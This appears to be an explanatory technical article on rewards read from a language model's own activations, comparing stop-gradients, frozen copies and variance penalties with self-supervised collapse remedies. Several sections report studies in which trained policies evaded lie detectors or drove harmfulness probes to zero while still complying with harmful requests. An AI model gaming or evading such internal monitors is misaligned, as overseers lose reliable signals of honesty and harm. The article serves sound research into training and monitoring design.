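# Stop-gradients and frozen targets as designs for self-read reward signals

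## What is a self-read reward, and how could it collapse?

A self-read reward is a training signal computed from a neural network's own internal activity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, something outside the network (a human rater, a unit test, another model) scores its outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. While a language model processes a text, the numbers in its middle layers vary with concepts such as honesty or harm, and a simple function can turn those numbers into a score that replaces the outside one. In 2026 several research groups trained language models on such scores to reduce hallucinations, harmful answers and cheating on tasks.

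But training changes the same network that produces the score. Self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from targets they produce themselves, has a related problem and several remedies for it. How much those remedies help with a reward depends on exactly what can go wrong.

### From activations to a reward

Suppose a language model answers customers' questions for an online shop. Its instructions list a certain laptop as refurbished, and a customer asks whether the laptop is new. The model sometimes admits that the laptop is refurbished and sometimes claims that it is new. The developer wants honest answers and decides to reward each answer with an honesty score read from one of the model's own middle layers.

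The network in training is the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y, and its weights θ determine those probabilities. For every word or word fragment, each layer of the network computes a vector called an *activation*, often several thousand numbers long. h is the activation at the chosen middle layer for the last word of the answer.

A *reader* turns h into a single number. The usual choice is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each entry of h by a fitted weight and adds the results:

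score = w · h + b

The developer fits w and b on labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. A simpler reader uses the *difference of means*. It subtracts the average activation of the dishonest examples from that of the honest ones to get a vector v, then scores a new answer by taking the dot product of its activation with v. If activations had only two entries, with an honest average of (3, 1) and a dishonest average of (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). An answer with activation (2.5, 4) would score 5, and one with (1.5, 4) would score 3. The second entry would not affect the score.

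The difference of means and a probe both estimate a *concept direction*, a direction in activation space associated with a concept, but they may find different ones. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the difference of means estimates how activations change with the concept if the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. A probe may find a different direction because that direction separates the examples better.

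Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a close counterpart to the reader in the shop example by fitting a logistic regression to a language model's middle layer at the final token of each response. The labelled examples matter as much as the formula. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one recipe, which pairs two copies of the same fact, one under instructions to be honest and one under a deceptive persona. The probe is given only the response, because the instruction would reveal the label. The same paper cautions that a high score on similar data cannot show whether a probe has picked up the behaviour or only something correlated with it. For example, if the shop's honest examples were all curt and its dishonest ones all cheerful, the "honesty" reader might measure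 cheerfulness.

What remains is to turn scores into learning. A *policy gradient* method samples several answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward r, and changes the weights so that better answers become more probable. In GRPO, the variant that Cundy and Gleave used, each answer's reward counts only relative to its group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

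change in θ ∝ Σᵢ advantageᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) makes answer i more likely. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from the original model's probabilities. In the shop example, r is the honesty score, and the *scoring model*, the network whose activations the reader reads, is the policy itself or some copy of it.

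### Why anyone would want such a reward

One reason to read a reward from a model's activations is that many goals are slow or expensive to check. A program can run a unit test in milliseconds, but somebody has to look up a claim about a historical figure to verify it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) call behaviours that are hard to verify open-ended. When they rewarded a model for repairing its hallucinations, they estimated that reading activations cost about a ninetieth as much per rewarded answer as their reference grader, a larger model with web search. Another reason is that a model trained on what raters see may learn to produce answers that only look honest. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) suggest that superficial compliance could be harder when the objective concerns the model's internals.

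This assumes that the activations contain information the outputs lack, and there is fair evidence that they can. In an extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model never produced the correct answer to a question in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe on its activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined a policy that had learned through reward to answer falsely, and did so on every trial of the tested condition. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts still recovered the truth at the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) Probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair backwards. The information was in the activations, but whether a probe recovered it depended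 on the examples used to fit the probe.

A model's stated judgement can also be a poorer guide than its activations. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google, write up to 256 candidate corrections for each hallucination, then picked the best by either probe score or the model's own rating from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes did better by nearly 15 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on the larger model's labels and Gemma's ratings did not use those labels.

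*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, offers some guesses about why a network would represent a fact and not use it. The context may not make clear whether the task calls for fact or fiction, earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence, or the parts of the network that check a fact may be only weakly connected to the parts that write the answer.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), however, argues that the internal signals behind hallucination detectors mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. Detectors did well (AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93) on hallucinations with no basis in what the model had stored about the subject. Hallucinations built from real associations with the subject involve much the same recall process as correct answers and are harder to tell apart from them. A reward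 read from such a signal might teach the shop's model to stick to familiar material rather than to be honest.

### The network as its own measuring instrument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the general practice "interpretability-in-the-loop training" in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks the human brain does something similar. On his account, compassion works through an innate reward that responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. He also accepts the standard objection that training can raise the score without improving the model's behavior. The shop's developer wants training to change what the model says to customers, but the score depends on both the answer and the activations it produces, so a change in either can raise it. If the activations change while the answers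 stay false, the model is no more honest and the developer can no longer use the score to measure honesty. Some critics conclude that nobody should train on such readings at all.

This worry is modelled on a problem in self-supervised learning. A typical method takes two altered versions of one photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured copy, and trains a network to give both the same representation. The representation of one version serves as the target for the other, so the photographs need no labels. But the network can match its targets perfectly by mapping every photograph to the same vector, without learning anything about the photographs. This failure is called *collapse*. Researchers prevent it by blocking gradients on the target's side, by producing the targets with a separate copy of the network that changes slowly or not at all, or by requiring that representations vary across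 inputs.

The analogy needs care because a constant is an ideal solution to a matching task but useless for a reward task. A reward could fail in two different ways.

### Saturation and decoupling

Of four possible answers to the question about the laptop, A and B truthfully describe it as refurbished, while C and D describe it as new. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

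| Answer | Working reader | Saturation | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No, it is refurbished." | 0.9 (+1.26) | 0.95 (0) | 0.9 (+1.34) |
| B: "It had an earlier owner, and we repaired it." | 0.7 (+0.63) | 0.95 (0) | 0.6 (−1.34) |
| C: "Yes, it is new." | 0.3 (−0.63) | 0.95 (0) | 0.8 (+0.45) |
| D: "Yes, straight from the factory." | 0.1 (−1.26) | 0.95 (0) | 0.7 (−0.45) |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

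With a working reader, training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. In *saturation*, every answer gets the same score. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy gradient vanishes, even if the average score is high. Saturation is the condition most similar to collapse, but it is not always a fault. If all four answers were honest, equal scores would be correct and the model would have nothing left to learn from that prompt. Saturation is harmful when answers that still differ in honesty start getting the same score.

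In *decoupling*, the scores still differ and learning continues, but the differences no longer track honesty. The mean has risen from 0.50 to 0.75 although two of the four answers are still false. The reader ranks the honest answer higher in only two of the four possible pairs of an honest and a dishonest answer, an AUROC of 0.5. The update now discourages the honest answer B and encourages the false answer C. Decoupling is more dangerous than saturation because a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Checking the spread of scores could also miss decoupling entirely, although it would catch saturation at once.

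The table holds the four texts fixed and changes their scores, so it shows a change in the scoring model. Decoupling can also result from changes in the text. A policy might discover that "To be completely open with you, this laptop is new" scores 0.9 because the opening phrase resembles the honest examples used to build the reader, even if the activations for any given text stay the same. Cundy and Gleave observed evasion that must have arisen this way, since their lie detector only labelled a fixed dataset and the policy learned from a reward model trained on those labels. Some of their GRPO runs ended with deception rates above 85%, while runs with a sufficiently sensitive detector or a strong enough KL penalty produced honest policies. Their scheme rewarded an undetected lie (2) more than the truth (1), so it encouraged evasion more directly than the shop's honesty score would.

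Libon and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores and behaviour using a different training signal. They trained models against harmfulness probes by sending gradients through the probe into the model's activations, so the signal was a loss on the activations, not a policy-gradient reward. When the probes stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a measure of compliance with harmful requests. This combines the two failures, because a loss of zero gives no further direction and the behaviour it was meant to remove remained. Results were much better when they kept updating the probes. In the experiment closest to the shop example, Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

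A reader can decouple from a concept that the network still represents. Fel and colleagues reran the harmfulness experiment for 400 updates on a Mistral model with gradients flowing through the probe. Afterward, the original reader had an AUROC of 0.30, worse than chance, while new linear readers fitted to the trained network reached 0.83 to 0.87. The network still separated harmful answers from safe ones, but along directions the original reader did not measure.

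### The designs to compare

To prevent these failures, a developer has to decide which network does the scoring, whether gradients may flow through the score, and whether the reader changes during training. With an *attached* reward, gradients flow through the score, so training can raise the score of a fixed answer by altering its activations. Training treats a *detached* reward as a plain number and can only change how likely each answer is.

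| Design | What moves during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy, attached reward | The policy, and with it the activations that the reader scores; gradients push on those activations directly | The reader |
| Live policy, detached reward | The policy; the scored activations drift as a side effect of other changes | The reader; each score counts as a constant within an update |
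| Frozen copy | The policy and the texts it writes | The scoring model and the reader, so a given text always gets the same score |
| Slow copy | The policy, and a scoring model that follows it as a moving average of its weights | The reader, and the rate at which the copy follows |
| Refitted reader | The policy, and the reader's weights, which the developer fits again as activations change | The labelled examples and the type of reader |
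| Variance constraint | The policy and its activations, within a limit | The reader, and a minimum spread that scores or activations must keep |

The rows can be combined. Libon and colleagues paired gradients through the live policy with a reader that they updated after every step, whereas Prasad and colleagues did not update either the reader or the scoring model. Detaching a reward does less than freezing the scoring model because, as Fel and colleagues note, a detached score still comes from a network whose weights change with every update. The same answer about the laptop can therefore score 0.3 on Monday and 0.8 on Friday, even if no gradient has passed through the reader.

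## How does self-supervised learning keep self-made targets from collapsing?

Stop-gradients, slowly updated copies, frozen copies and variance constraints each prevent collapse only under certain conditions. The stop-gradient, the best known of these, fails completely without a second component that gets much less attention.

*Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (Lee and Lee, 2023) sorts the ways to prevent collapse into four groups. Contrastive methods push the representations of different images apart. Clustering methods cluster the images and train the network to predict the clusters. Methods in the third group keep each feature's variance high and remove correlations between features, and those in the fourth treat the two sides of the comparison differently. The designs for self-read rewards borrow from the last two groups.

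### A loss that a constant can satisfy

Call the two altered versions of an image its *views*, x₁ and x₂, and the network that turns each view into a vector the encoder, f. The matching task then has the loss

L = E ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

E is the average over images and alterations. A collapsed encoder reaches the lowest possible loss, zero. A useful encoder normally has a higher loss, because two crops of one photograph rarely get exactly the same vector. Better optimization of this loss therefore makes collapse more likely.

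The same flaw appears in reinforcement learning when an agent learns to predict its own future representations. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares this with ordinary value learning, in which an agent also builds targets from its own predictions. A value target includes the reward the agent just received from its environment, which ties it to something outside the network, while a target made only of representations lacks that tie.

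### SimSiam: the stop-gradient and its partner

In 2020 many researchers thought that a network without contrasting examples needed a slowly moving copy of itself to avoid collapse. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed otherwise with a method called SimSiam. It uses one encoder for both views and adds a *predictor*, a small network h that tries to guess the second view's representation from the first:

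L = −cos( h(f(x₁)), stopgrad(f(x₂)) )

The stop-gradient leaves the value of f(x₂) unchanged but treats it as a constant when the gradient is computed, so training moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. The full loss adds a second term in which the views swap roles.

Chen and He tested the stop-gradient by training SimSiam with and without it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's representations reached 67.7% accuracy with the stop-gradient and 0.1% (chance level) without it. Without the stop-gradient, the loss fell to its minimum of −1 almost immediately, and the representations no longer varied between images. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the rest of the architecture does not prevent collapse on its own.

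This result made the stop-gradient famous, but a second ablation in the same paper matters as much. With the stop-gradient in place and the predictor removed, accuracy was again 0.1%. Chen and He explain that when each view serves as the target in turn and there is no predictor, the stop-gradient only halves the gradient and leaves its direction unchanged.

### An example with one weight

The arithmetic is easiest to see when each view is a single number. Let both views have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two views of the same image. The encoder multiplies its input by one weight w (unrelated to the reader's weights in the shop example). The squared loss is

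L = E(wx₁ − wx₂)² = w²(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.2w²

and its gradient is 0.4w. Gradient descent shrinks w towards zero, where every image has the representation 0. A stop-gradient on wx₂ removes that side's contribution and leaves

2E[(wx₁ − wx₂)x₁] = 2w(1 − 0.9) = 0.2w

so w still shrinks, only more slowly. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, after 100 steps w is about 0.017 without the stop-gradient and 0.13 with it.

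Now let a predictor multiply wx₁ by a number p before the comparison. The best linear guess of x₂ is 0.9x₁, so the best value of p is 0.9. With the target blocked, the gradient for w is

2pw(p − 0.9)

which is zero when p = 0.9. The weight survives at whatever value it had.

| | No predictor | Predictor at its best value, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop-gradient | 0.4w | 0.38w |
| Stop-gradient on the target | 0.2w | 0 |

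The two views never agree exactly, and without a predictor the encoder can reduce the remaining error by shrinking its outputs. A good predictor already adjusts for the disagreement as well as possible, so shrinking the outputs on the predictor's side doesn't reduce the error further. Shrinking the target still would, and that effect accounts for all of the 0.38w in the upper right cell. The stop-gradient removes it by blocking the gradient through the target.

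A stop-gradient on the wrong side also fails to prevent collapse. If it blocks the predictor's input but lets gradients flow through the target, the gradient is still 0.38w. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, tried this reversed arrangement in full-sized networks and got 1% accuracy, against 66.62% for standard SimSiam. They also got 1% with a predictor on both sides.

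The example simplifies SimSiam, which compares only the directions of its vectors. Shrinking the vectors would therefore not lower its loss, and collapse in SimSiam means that they all point the same way.

### How good must the predictor be?

In practice the predictor starts somewhere else and has to learn. Suppose p starts at 1 and learns α times as fast as w. For very small steps, w² − p²/α stays constant during training, so we can work out where w ends up. If w starts at 0.4 and α = 1, w shrinks to zero while p stalls at about 0.92. If α = 10, p reaches 0.9 before w collapses, and w settles at about 0.38. A slow predictor therefore lets the encoder collapse even with the stop-gradient in place.

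In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) derived this conserved quantity for linear networks with many features. They also proved that the encoder's weights go to zero without the stop-gradient, as long as the shrinking force never fades away, and that a similar decay occurs without a predictor. Their more detailed results also assume that the data has no preferred direction, the predictor is symmetric, and the target is always a multiple of the encoder.

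Tang and colleagues proved a more general result for a predictor that is always optimal. Let F be a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature, and let the matrix P be the predictor. The predictions are A = FP, and the stop-gradient holds the targets constant. D is the gradient of the loss with respect to A.

1. The predictor is at its optimum, so its own gradient is zero: FᵀD = 0.
2. The gradient for the features is G = DPᵀ.
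3. Multiplying by Fᵀ gives FᵀG = (FᵀD)Pᵀ = 0. Every change to the features is perpendicular to the features that already exist.
4. Training moves F in the direction −G, so FᵀF changes at the rate −(GᵀF + FᵀG) = 0.

The *Gram matrix* FᵀF contains the squared length of every feature and the dot product of every pair. Since it stays constant, the features can rotate together but cannot shrink or merge. Step 2 needs the stop-gradient because, without it, F would also appear in the targets and add a term to G that step 1 does not cancel.

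This protects the features as a set but not any particular feature, because rotation can change what each one represents. One feature could even become constant across inputs while keeping its length, although with several independent features, at most one combination of them can be constant. The guarantee is therefore weak for a reader that depends on a single direction.

The proof assumes an encoder that works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for every state of the environment, and training in infinitely small steps. Tang and colleagues tested how much the result depends on its conditions by training pairs of features on 100 randomly generated environments. The features started out perpendicular and stayed nearly perpendicular when gradients were blocked from the target and the predictor was left undisturbed. They drifted towards each other when gradients could flow into the target,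 and also when random noise disturbed the predictor. With larger learning rates, the features partly collapsed even with gradients blocked and no noise in the predictor.

Avoiding collapse does not ensure that the features are useful. When transitions between states are symmetric, the same learning dynamics make the features capture steadily more about those transitions. But in a three-state environment that Tang and colleagues built as a counterexample, the features barely improved on their random starting point.

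Tian and colleagues tried solving for the best linear predictor at every step, as the theorem might suggest. On STL-10, a smaller image collection, this reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 74% to 75% when the predictor learned by gradient descent. According to their theory, this happens because an encoder whose size can change only as the predictor changes cannot grow if the predictor moves too fast. They did better with DirectPred, which sets the predictor from the main directions of variation in its inputs. On ImageNet it reached 72.4%, nearly the same as a trained two-layer predictor (72.5%) and better than a trained linear one (69.9%).

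Researchers still disagree about why SimSiam works in deep networks. Chen and He suggested that it alternates between choosing a target for each image and fitting the encoder to those targets, with the predictor approximating an average over many alterations of the image. If that were right, computing the average directly should make the predictor unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 10 and then 25 alterations, and the network collapsed both times. They instead split each representation into a part common to all images and a part specific to one image. In their analysis, the predictor and stop-gradient together work against the common part, and a predictor that only adds a constant vector is enough to prevent collapse.

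The predictor may also be replaceable. Lee and Lee take two images at a time, find which of the images' views lie closest together, and use this to choose the target views. The images drift apart without an explicit repelling term, and Lee and Lee report that training does not collapse even without a predictor.

### Why a few ambiguous examples are enough

Every loss of this kind has a constant solution, but training does not always reach it. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) looked for the cause of collapse using a model small enough to solve exactly. The model has no network. Each sample and each class label has its own vector, and training moves each label and its samples towards each other.

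If every sample fits exactly one class, each class settles at the average of its own starting vectors and the classes stay apart. The trouble starts with samples that cannot be classified consistently, because of wrong labels or a network too limited to tell them apart, for example. The model represents them as a fraction r of samples that have to match every label at once. These samples settle at the average of all the labels, v̄, and pull each label vᵢ towards it. At equilibrium

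vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + rv̄

which is only possible if vᵢ = v̄. Every label has the same vector, however small r is, as long as it is not zero.

The size of r determines how fast this happens. Samples fit their labels at a rate γ, while labels merge at a rate of about γr. If 5% of samples are ambiguous, merging is therefore 20 times slower than fitting. Small image classifiers trained with learnable labels showed the same two stages, with accuracy on the training data rising quickly and then declining. In a handwritten-digit run with a projection layer but no stop-gradient, the loss kept falling as accuracy got worse, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the collapse.

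Yao and colleagues then added a linear projection W, which plays the role of SimSiam's predictor. The only equilibrium is still the collapsed one unless a stop-gradient is also used. Labels can then stay apart in directions where W² = 1 − r, provided they average to zero there. For example, if two labels are at +1 and −1 and 19% of samples are ambiguous, W = 0.9 keeps the distance between the labels stable, since 0.9² = 1 − 0.19. The projection absorbs the pull of the ambiguous samples, much as p absorbed the disagreement between views in the one-weight example.

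These equilibria show that a separated solution exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments on image data are single runs of limited length. Yao and colleagues also note that some labels can merge while others stay apart. Still, the model plausibly explains why collapse can take a long time to appear, so that a short test might not detect it.

### Targets that move slowly

BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes its targets from a second network. The second network's weights ξ follow the encoder's weights θ as an exponential moving average:

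ξ ← 0.996ξ + 0.004θ

Each step replaces 0.4% of the old average, so half of it disappears after about 173 steps. No gradient flows into ξ, so BYOL always has a stop-gradient as well. Chen and He argue that this obscured whether the moving average or the stop-gradient was preventing collapse. The BYOL paper first reported 0.3% accuracy without the moving average, but later reported 66.9% without it when the predictor learned ten times as fast. The moving average was therefore not essential, since a fast predictor could replace it.

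In the one-weight example, an encoder without a predictor moves towards 0.9 times the target's weight, because that best matches noisy views. The target then slowly follows the encoder down. At BYOL's rate, both weights halve about every 1,700 steps, so the delay slows the collapse considerably but does not stop it. This agrees with Tian and colleagues, who list the predictor and the stop-gradient as the two essential parts of BYOL. Zhang and colleagues did better with a different kind of average. They used a running average of each image's own past representations as its target, and the network reached 46.57% without a predictor.

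Tian and colleagues compare the moving average to a curriculum. Early in training, the encoder's weights grow quickly and the target lags behind, which gives the predictor an easier goal that gets harder as the target catches up. How much this helps depends on the predictor. On STL-10, accuracy with a symmetric linear predictor was 75.09% with the moving average and 36.62% without it, but with an ordinary linear predictor it was 74.51% and 72.85%. A very slow target also slows down training and can trap more features at zero.

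DINO (Caron et al., 2021) keeps the moving average and drops the predictor. Its networks output a probability for each of many categories that have no predefined meaning, and the student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of the teacher, its slowly updated copy. The networks could collapse by giving the highest probability to the same category for every image, or by giving all categories equal probabilities for every image. DINO uses a separate operation to prevent each kind of collapse.

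*Centring* subtracts a running average of the teacher's outputs, so that no category is the most likely one for every image. *Sharpening* divides the outputs by a small number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Suppose there are two categories, and the teacher gives image A the outputs (3.0, 1.0) and image B (3.2, 0.8). The first category is then more likely for both images, with probabilities of 88% and 92%. Centring subtracts the average (3.1, 0.9) and leaves (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The first category now has a probability of 45% for A and 55% for B, so the images differ, but both distributions are close to uniform. Sharpening with a temperature of 0.05 changes these probabilities to about 2% and 98%.

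Centring evens out the categories, so on its own it would push the network towards uniform outputs. Sharpening counteracts this, but on its own it can turn a small shared preference into a single category for every image, which centring prevents. DINO therefore depends on a balance between the two, and on a running average that represents the images the network currently sees.

### Targets that never move

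A frozen teacher prevents collapse because training cannot change its targets. In the one-weight example, let the target be ux₂ with a fixed weight u = 1. The gradient for w is 2(w − 0.9), so w settles at 0.9. The example needs neither a predictor nor a moving average, and a stop-gradient would make no difference because the target has no trainable weights. Yao and colleagues make the same observation about ordinary classifiers, whose labels cannot merge because they are fixed.

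A frozen teacher cannot improve. If it gives two kinds of image the same vector, the loss does not reward the student for separating them, and a teacher that gave every image the same vector would train the student to do the same. A poor teacher can still help somewhat. "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL) reports that a network trained to match a fixed, randomly initialized network learned much better features than the random network had. That finding motivated BYOL's method, in which the teacher gradually improves as the student does.

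More recent work suggests that the teacher need not keep improving. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) first trains a teacher to reconstruct hidden parts of a video pixel by pixel, then freezes it and trains a student to predict the teacher's representations of hidden parts. These students performed better than comparable networks trained with a moving-average teacher, and small, mediocre teachers still produced strong students. The teacher learned from actual pixels before it was frozen, so its fixed targets still had an outside source.

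### Requiring representations to vary

Instead of changing how targets are produced, a developer can make the constant solution expensive. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, call this family information maximization. One of its members, VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization), adds two penalties to the matching loss. The first is a hinge on the spread of each feature zⱼ over a batch of images:

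V = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

Here d is the number of features, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The penalty is zero for any feature whose standard deviation is at least about 1, and increases as the standard deviation falls below that.

In the one-weight example, the standard deviation of wx is |w|. If we leave out ε and give the hinge a weight μ, the total loss for w between 0 and 1 is 0.2w² + μ(1 − w), and its gradient is 0.4w − μ. If μ is 0.2, w settles at 0.5. If μ is 0.4 or more, w rises to 1, where the hinge becomes zero. This calculation uses no stop-gradient or predictor, but the penalty has to be strong enough to counteract the matching loss. The square root also matters, because the gradient of a penalty on the variance w² would be proportional to w and so would shrink as the feature approached collapse.

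The hinge alone would accept a network that copied one varying number into every feature. VICReg's second penalty prevents this by adding up the squared covariances between different features:

C = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

Two identical features with variance 1 have a covariance of 1, so duplicating a feature raises the loss. Neither the variance penalty nor the covariance penalty depends on what the features represent. The matching loss favors whatever the two views have in common, so a tint that survives every crop could satisfy all three terms as well as an object's shape could. A minimum spread therefore constrains only how much the features vary, which leaves open whether it could keep a reward reader tied to honesty.

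*LeJEPA* (2025) goes further and prescribes the shape of the whole distribution of representations. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts the representation of one part of an input from another part. LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg, projects the representations onto many random directions and penalizes any projection that departs from a standard bell curve. If every projection matched, the representations would form an *isotropic Gaussian*, a cloud with the same spread in all directions and no correlation between features. The penalty discourages collapse because a constant representation has no spread in any direction.

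According to *LeJEPA*, this shape minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks, and the penalty makes stop-gradients and teacher-student pairs unnecessary. The experiments cover more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the method matches the best existing results. This is good evidence that an explicit constraint can replace the asymmetric designs when the goal is a general-purpose representation.

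Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, report that SIGReg does not reach its target, an isotropic Gaussian, in practice. They also argue that this target conflicts with the matching loss, which links a representation's length to its direction, whereas the Gaussian makes them independent. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately and matches LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer epochs. These findings do not show that LeJEPA collapses, but they suggest that preventing collapse requires much less than a perfect Gaussian, and that a constraint's success does not confirm the theory behind it.

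All these tools were built for losses that are lowest when two representations match, whereas a reward has no target to match and training pushes it up.

| Tool | What it holds fixed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient with a predictor | The target within each update and, in the linear theory, the lengths and angles of the features | A predictor on the trained side only, which learns fast enough to stay near its best value |
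| Moving-average target | Most of the target network's weights from one step to the next | Usually a predictor, or another safeguard such as centring with sharpening |
| Centring and sharpening | The average of the teacher's outputs, and how extreme its probabilities are | Outputs in the form of categories, a representative running average, and a balance between the two operations |
| Frozen teacher | The target for every input throughout training | A teacher that already represents what the student needs to learn |
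| Variance and covariance penalties | A minimum spread for each feature and a limit on duplication | Penalties strong enough to resist the matching loss, and views whose common content is useful |
| Isotropic Gaussian penalty | The shape of the whole distribution of representations | A shape that suits later tasks and that training can reach; Das and Chaudhari dispute both |

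## What does a stop-gradient block when the self-made signal is a reward?

A stop-gradient around a self-read reward prevents training from raising the reward by changing the activations behind an answer. Training can then raise it only by changing which answers the policy writes. The reward has no target for the stop-gradient to keep fixed.

### Matching and maximizing

The gradient of a matching loss is zero once its two sides agree, but the gradient of a linear score w · h + b is never zero. Adding 0.1w to the activation h raises the score by a tenth of w's squared length, however high the score already is, so with w = (3, 4) each addition raises it by 2.5 points. A developer can cap the score, for instance by converting it to a probability, but a capped score is still highest when every answer is scored as honest, including false ones.

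A stop-gradient can also block more of the gradient when the self-made signal is a reward. SimSiam's encoder still learns from the gradient through the prediction, whereas a policy-gradient method can learn even if every gradient path through the score is blocked, because it needs only the numerical value of each reward.

The theory behind the stop-gradient does not carry over either. In the proof by Tang and colleagues, features kept their lengths and angles because an optimal predictor made the gradient perpendicular to them, FᵀD = 0. A reward has no predictor to supply this condition. Let F hold the activations of N fixed answers, and let the objective be their average linear score. Every row of D is then w/N, and

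FᵀD = h̄wᵀ

where h̄ is the average activation. Unless h̄ happens to be zero, the features can grow, shrink or merge.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduces DreamerV2, an agent that uses stop-gradients for both purposes. DreamerV2 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and trains its policy on sequences of events that this model predicts. The world model makes two estimates of the current state, one with the current image and one without it, and a matching loss draws them together. DreamerV2 computes this loss twice, with the stop-gradient on a different side each time. The version that moves the estimate made without the image has a weight of 0.8 and the other has 0.2, so the stop-gradients let the two estimates approach each other at different rates. The policy's loss applies a stop-gradient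 to the amount by which an action's return exceeded the expected return, so this part of the loss can change only the action's probability.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let r_θ(x, y) be the score of answer y when the live policy is the scoring model. The weights θ affect the average score twice, through the probabilities and through the activations:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r_θ(x, y)

The product rule gives one sum for each effect:

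∇J = Σ_y r_θ ∇π_θ + Σ_y π_θ ∇r_θ

Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, both sums are averages over answers sampled from the policy:

∇J = E[ r_θ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] + E[ ∇r_θ(x, y) ]

The first average is the *policy-gradient term*, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second is the *direct term*, which raises the score of an answer whose text stays the same. With a linear reader, ∇r_θ is the gradient of w · h, so the direct term pushes activations along w, the direction the reader measures.

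Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derived this two-part form for any average where the same parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity being averaged. Fel and colleagues apply it to concept scores summed over the tokens of an answer. They note that detaching the score removes the second term and leaves the first.

A frozen copy also has no direct term, because its score does not depend on θ. ∇r is therefore zero, and the policy-gradient term is the whole gradient of J. When the live policy does the scoring, ∇r is usually not zero, but the stop-gradient discards it, so training no longer follows the gradient of the policy's average score. If the discarded term is larger than the remaining one and points the other way, a training step lowers that average.

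Policy-gradient methods do not need the direct term. As Schulman and colleagues explain, the first term requires only sampled values, so it works for rewards that have no useful derivative, such as a unit test that either passes or fails. A standard GRPO implementation receives each reward as a plain number after the policy has finished writing. If that number is a probe score, it is already detached, so an explicit stop-gradient would change nothing.

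### Where gradients do pass through the score

The direct term appears when a developer trains on the probe score as a loss, as Libon and colleagues did. Their loss is the *hinge* max(0, 1 + z), where z is a token's harmfulness score. The objective they write down consists of this hinge and a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless exchanges. It contains no log-probabilities of the sampled answers, so the part that depends on the probe is the direct term alone, computed on text that the current model wrote. Fel and colleagues, however, cite this method as one that keeps both terms.

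A hinge can bring together activations that the reader is supposed to separate. Suppose a harmless token scores −2 and a harmful one scores 1. The hinge has no gradient below −1, so it pushes directly only on the harmful token. If nothing else moves, that token's score falls to −1 and the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. The reader then classifies both tokens as harmless, even though the text of the harmful token has not changed.

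The direct term also trains only part of the network. An activation at layer 19 depends only on the weights up to layer 19, so a reader at that layer sends no gradient to the layers above it. The model's answers still change because the upper layers receive different inputs. The policy-gradient term can change weights at every layer, since all of them affect the probability of an answer.

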